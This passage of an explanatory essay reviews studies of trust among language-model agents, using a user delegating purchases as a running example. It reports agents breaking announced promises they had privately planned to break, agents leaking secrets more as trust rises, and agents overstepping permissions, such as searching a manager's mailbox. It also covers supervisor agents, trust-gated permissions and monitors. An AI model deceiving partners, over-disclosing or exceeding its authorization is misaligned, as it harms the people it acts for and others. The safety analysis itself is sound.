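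The methods that raised one kind of trust often failed to raise another. Across methods, the correlation between questionnaire answers and the other two measures ranged from weak to strongly negative. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner used the same arguments each time. Ann will learn more about whether her agent trusts Ben by reading what it paid him and what it told him than by asking it.

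### Believing what other agents announce

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, studied what happens when agents can make promises to one another. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, heard what they said they would do, and then acted. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness.

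No model was consistently honest or dishonest. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in one game and 15% in another, Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%. A model's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore weak evidence of its honesty in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the models' private plans.

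The most damaging mistakes came in a game where five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish because the others pay most of the extra cost. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would. GPT and Claude made such announcements and then ordered the expensive dish. Llama averaged 0.82 points when playing with four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 when playing with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62.

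Llama would have got 2 points by ordering the expensive dish like everyone else. It kept losing for all ten rounds, even though it saw every outcome. It did even worse when it announced last, because it had heard more false promises to act on. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where players gained less from having their false announcements believed.

An agent can break its announcement without betraying anyone. In all-Llama groups, nearly all the agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Agents can also rate each other as trustworthy without cooperating. When Claude and GPT played together, they soon stopped lying about ordering the expensive dish but kept ordering it. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their earnings stayed at 2 points.

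Before Ann lets an agent pay sellers in advance, she could test it with a pretend seller who promises delivery every round but never delivers. If the agent is still paying in the fifth round, it isn't ready to handle her money.

### More trust, more disclosure

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trust between agents both helps them work together and makes them give away too much. One agent held a secret, such as a warehouse password, and another asked it for help. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 1,488 exchanges in 19 invented scenarios set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony.

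They compared each answer with the minimum information the task required. A manager who is planning a budget, for example, needs the total payroll but not each employee's salary. The over-exposure rate is the share of exchanges in which the agent disclosed more than the minimum. Authorization drift measures how much that rate changes with trust. It is the variance of the rate across the three trust levels:

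```
drift = average of (rate at each trust level - mean rate)^2
```

| Model | Rate at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

Every model disclosed more as trust rose. Low drift does not necessarily mean that an agent protects its secrets, because an agent that always gave them away would have a drift of zero. When Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek on different software for connecting agents, its drift fell to 0.007, but its over-exposure rate was higher at every trust level (38%, 55% and 56%).

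The evidence that trust also improved the agents' work is much weaker. Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust in all four models. But the success rates they give for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and they give no separate success rates for the other three models.

In some scenarios, an agent can hardly succeed without over-exposure. In one, a warehouse is on fire and the manager can't move the gold out alone. An employee offers to help but needs the password. GPT and DeepSeek never gave it at the lowest trust level and always gave it at the other two. Giving the password counts as over-exposure under the researchers' strict standard, though most owners would rather share it than lose the gold.

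Three other scenarios are better evidence of harm. Each involves a game or drill with its own made-up code or location, so nobody needs the real one. At the highest trust level, DeepSeek disclosed too much in every run of two of these scenarios and in half the runs of the third. In one of the three, it did so at every trust level. GPT never disclosed too much in any of them. But each figure is based on only a handful of runs.

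### When trust is an instruction

Another objection is that the agents never came to trust anyone. In many scenarios, the researchers told the agent "You don't trust Jay at all" or "you trust Jay very much". An agent could reasonably read the second sentence as permission to tell Jay things, as an employee might if her boss said it. Xu and colleagues also describe the trust setting as adjusting how readily the agent refuses and how much detail it gives. If the set-up did this directly, it built in some of the extra disclosure.

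The experiment by Buyl and colleagues partly answers the objection, because friendly conversation alone made models easier to persuade. But it didn't make them more trusting in every way, since DeepSeek invested a smaller share of large budgets after the conversation than without it. A better test of the paradox would let agents earn each other's trust over many exchanges and count completed tasks separately from disclosed secrets.

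The result matters to Ann even if it is mostly about wording. If she tells her agent that Ben is an old friend, she may only want it to be polite to him, but the agent might tell him when she will be away.

### Two defences

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce disclosure. First, they split a secret among several agents so that no single agent could reveal all of it. Second, they had a supervising agent coach the agent holding the secret and check its outgoing messages, which the supervisor could shorten or block.

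| Model and defence | Rate at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, supervisor | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| Llama, no defence | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Llama, split secrets | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama, supervisor | 9% | 24% | 36% |

Both defences helped most when trust was high, but even then the agents disclosed too much in more than a third of exchanges. When trust was low, splitting secrets raised the rate of over-exposure. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages that splitting requires, some of which their strict measure counts as slight exposure even though they contain no personal data. If DeepSeek dealt only with partners it trusted at 0.1 or 0.9, more than 45% of them would have to be at 0.9 for splitting to reduce over-exposure overall on that measure.

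Both defences also take extra time. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither materially reduces task success, but they give no success rates with the defences in use. A supervisor that blocked the password during the fire would lower the over-exposure rate but lose the gold.

### Permissions that an agent has to earn

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent permissions only while it keeps earning them. The system scores each agent on five things, including whether it makes accurate statements, cooperates and stays within its role. A low score for accuracy pulls down the others, and the weakest scores count most in the total, so an agent can't make up for false statements by being agreeable. A failed check counts three times as much as a passed one, so an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores about 0.75. If the total falls below the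 threshold for a permission, the agent loses that permission at once.

In a numerical simulation without any language models, an agent started out reliable and then began to fail 70% of its accuracy checks while remaining cooperative. It lost its high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. A system that measured only cooperation would have let it keep the permission.

Nipu and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks this would leave unfinished, and the number could be large. With their settings, three steps would lower the agent's accuracy score only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so its total was probably already close to the threshold of 0.55. A reliable agent could then lose its permissions after a few unlucky checks. The system also depends on the checks catching the problem, so an agent that passes all of them until it can do something very profitable keeps its permissions until then.

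Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, let an agent earn more freedom through good behaviour, but only up to a fixed ceiling. Ann might let her agent spend $20 at first and up to $100 after several good purchases, but it would need new permission from her to spend more. They argue that the ceiling has to be fixed because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success. Permission can also lapse when the agent changes in a way Ann hasn't approved, such as by gaining a new tool or handing work to another agent.

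Zhang and Zhang prove that such an agent can't exceed the ceiling, provided a monitor correctly checks every action the limits cover and the agent can't alter the monitor. They don't claim that the agent will spend wisely within the ceiling. A fixed ceiling will also block some useful purchases, and if Ann has to approve too many exceptions, she may stop reading them.

### What to fix before delegating

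Ann shouldn't rely on written instructions alone to enforce her limits. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks that each included a tempting shortcut the agent had no permission to take. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without overstepping. Because every task included a temptation, these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But they are high enough that Ann should limit what the agent can reach, for example by giving it a prepaid card and access to a single email folder.

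Ann needs to limit the total amount at risk as well as each payment, because an agent with a $20 limit per payment can still lose $1,000 in 50 payments. If it misjudges one seller, it may also misjudge similar ones. The total should therefore be an amount she could afford to lose if every seller cheated. This limit can count only advance payments for unfinished work, so that a payment stops counting once Ann confirms that the job is done.

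To control what the agent discloses, she can list what a repairman needs, such as her address, the boiler's model number and a suitable time. Keeping everything else from the agent is safest, since it can't reveal information it doesn't have. Instead of telling it that the repair is worth $160 to her, she can tell it to accept any price up to $100 and ask her about anything higher. Even if it reveals that limit, Ben can charge at most $100 without her approval, and she still gains $60 from an honest repair.

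The agent should ask Ann before it does anything she can't undo, and whenever a seller changes the terms or says the matter is urgent. Xu and colleagues found an over-exposure rate of 41% for emergencies and requests outside the agent's normal task, compared with 20% when someone impersonated a person in authority. An honest seller may have a real emergency, but a short wait for Ann's approval will usually do him little harm.

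She also has to decide how large a payment must be before the agent asks for her approval. Suppose each question takes $2 worth of her time, 5% of the payments the agent proposes are bad, and she would catch half of those. Asking then saves her 2.5% of the payment on average, so it is worthwhile for payments above $80. If she gets so many questions that she starts approving payments without thinking and catches only one bad payment in ten, asking is worthwhile only above $400. She should have the agent ask only about large or unusual payments and rely on the spending limit for the rest.
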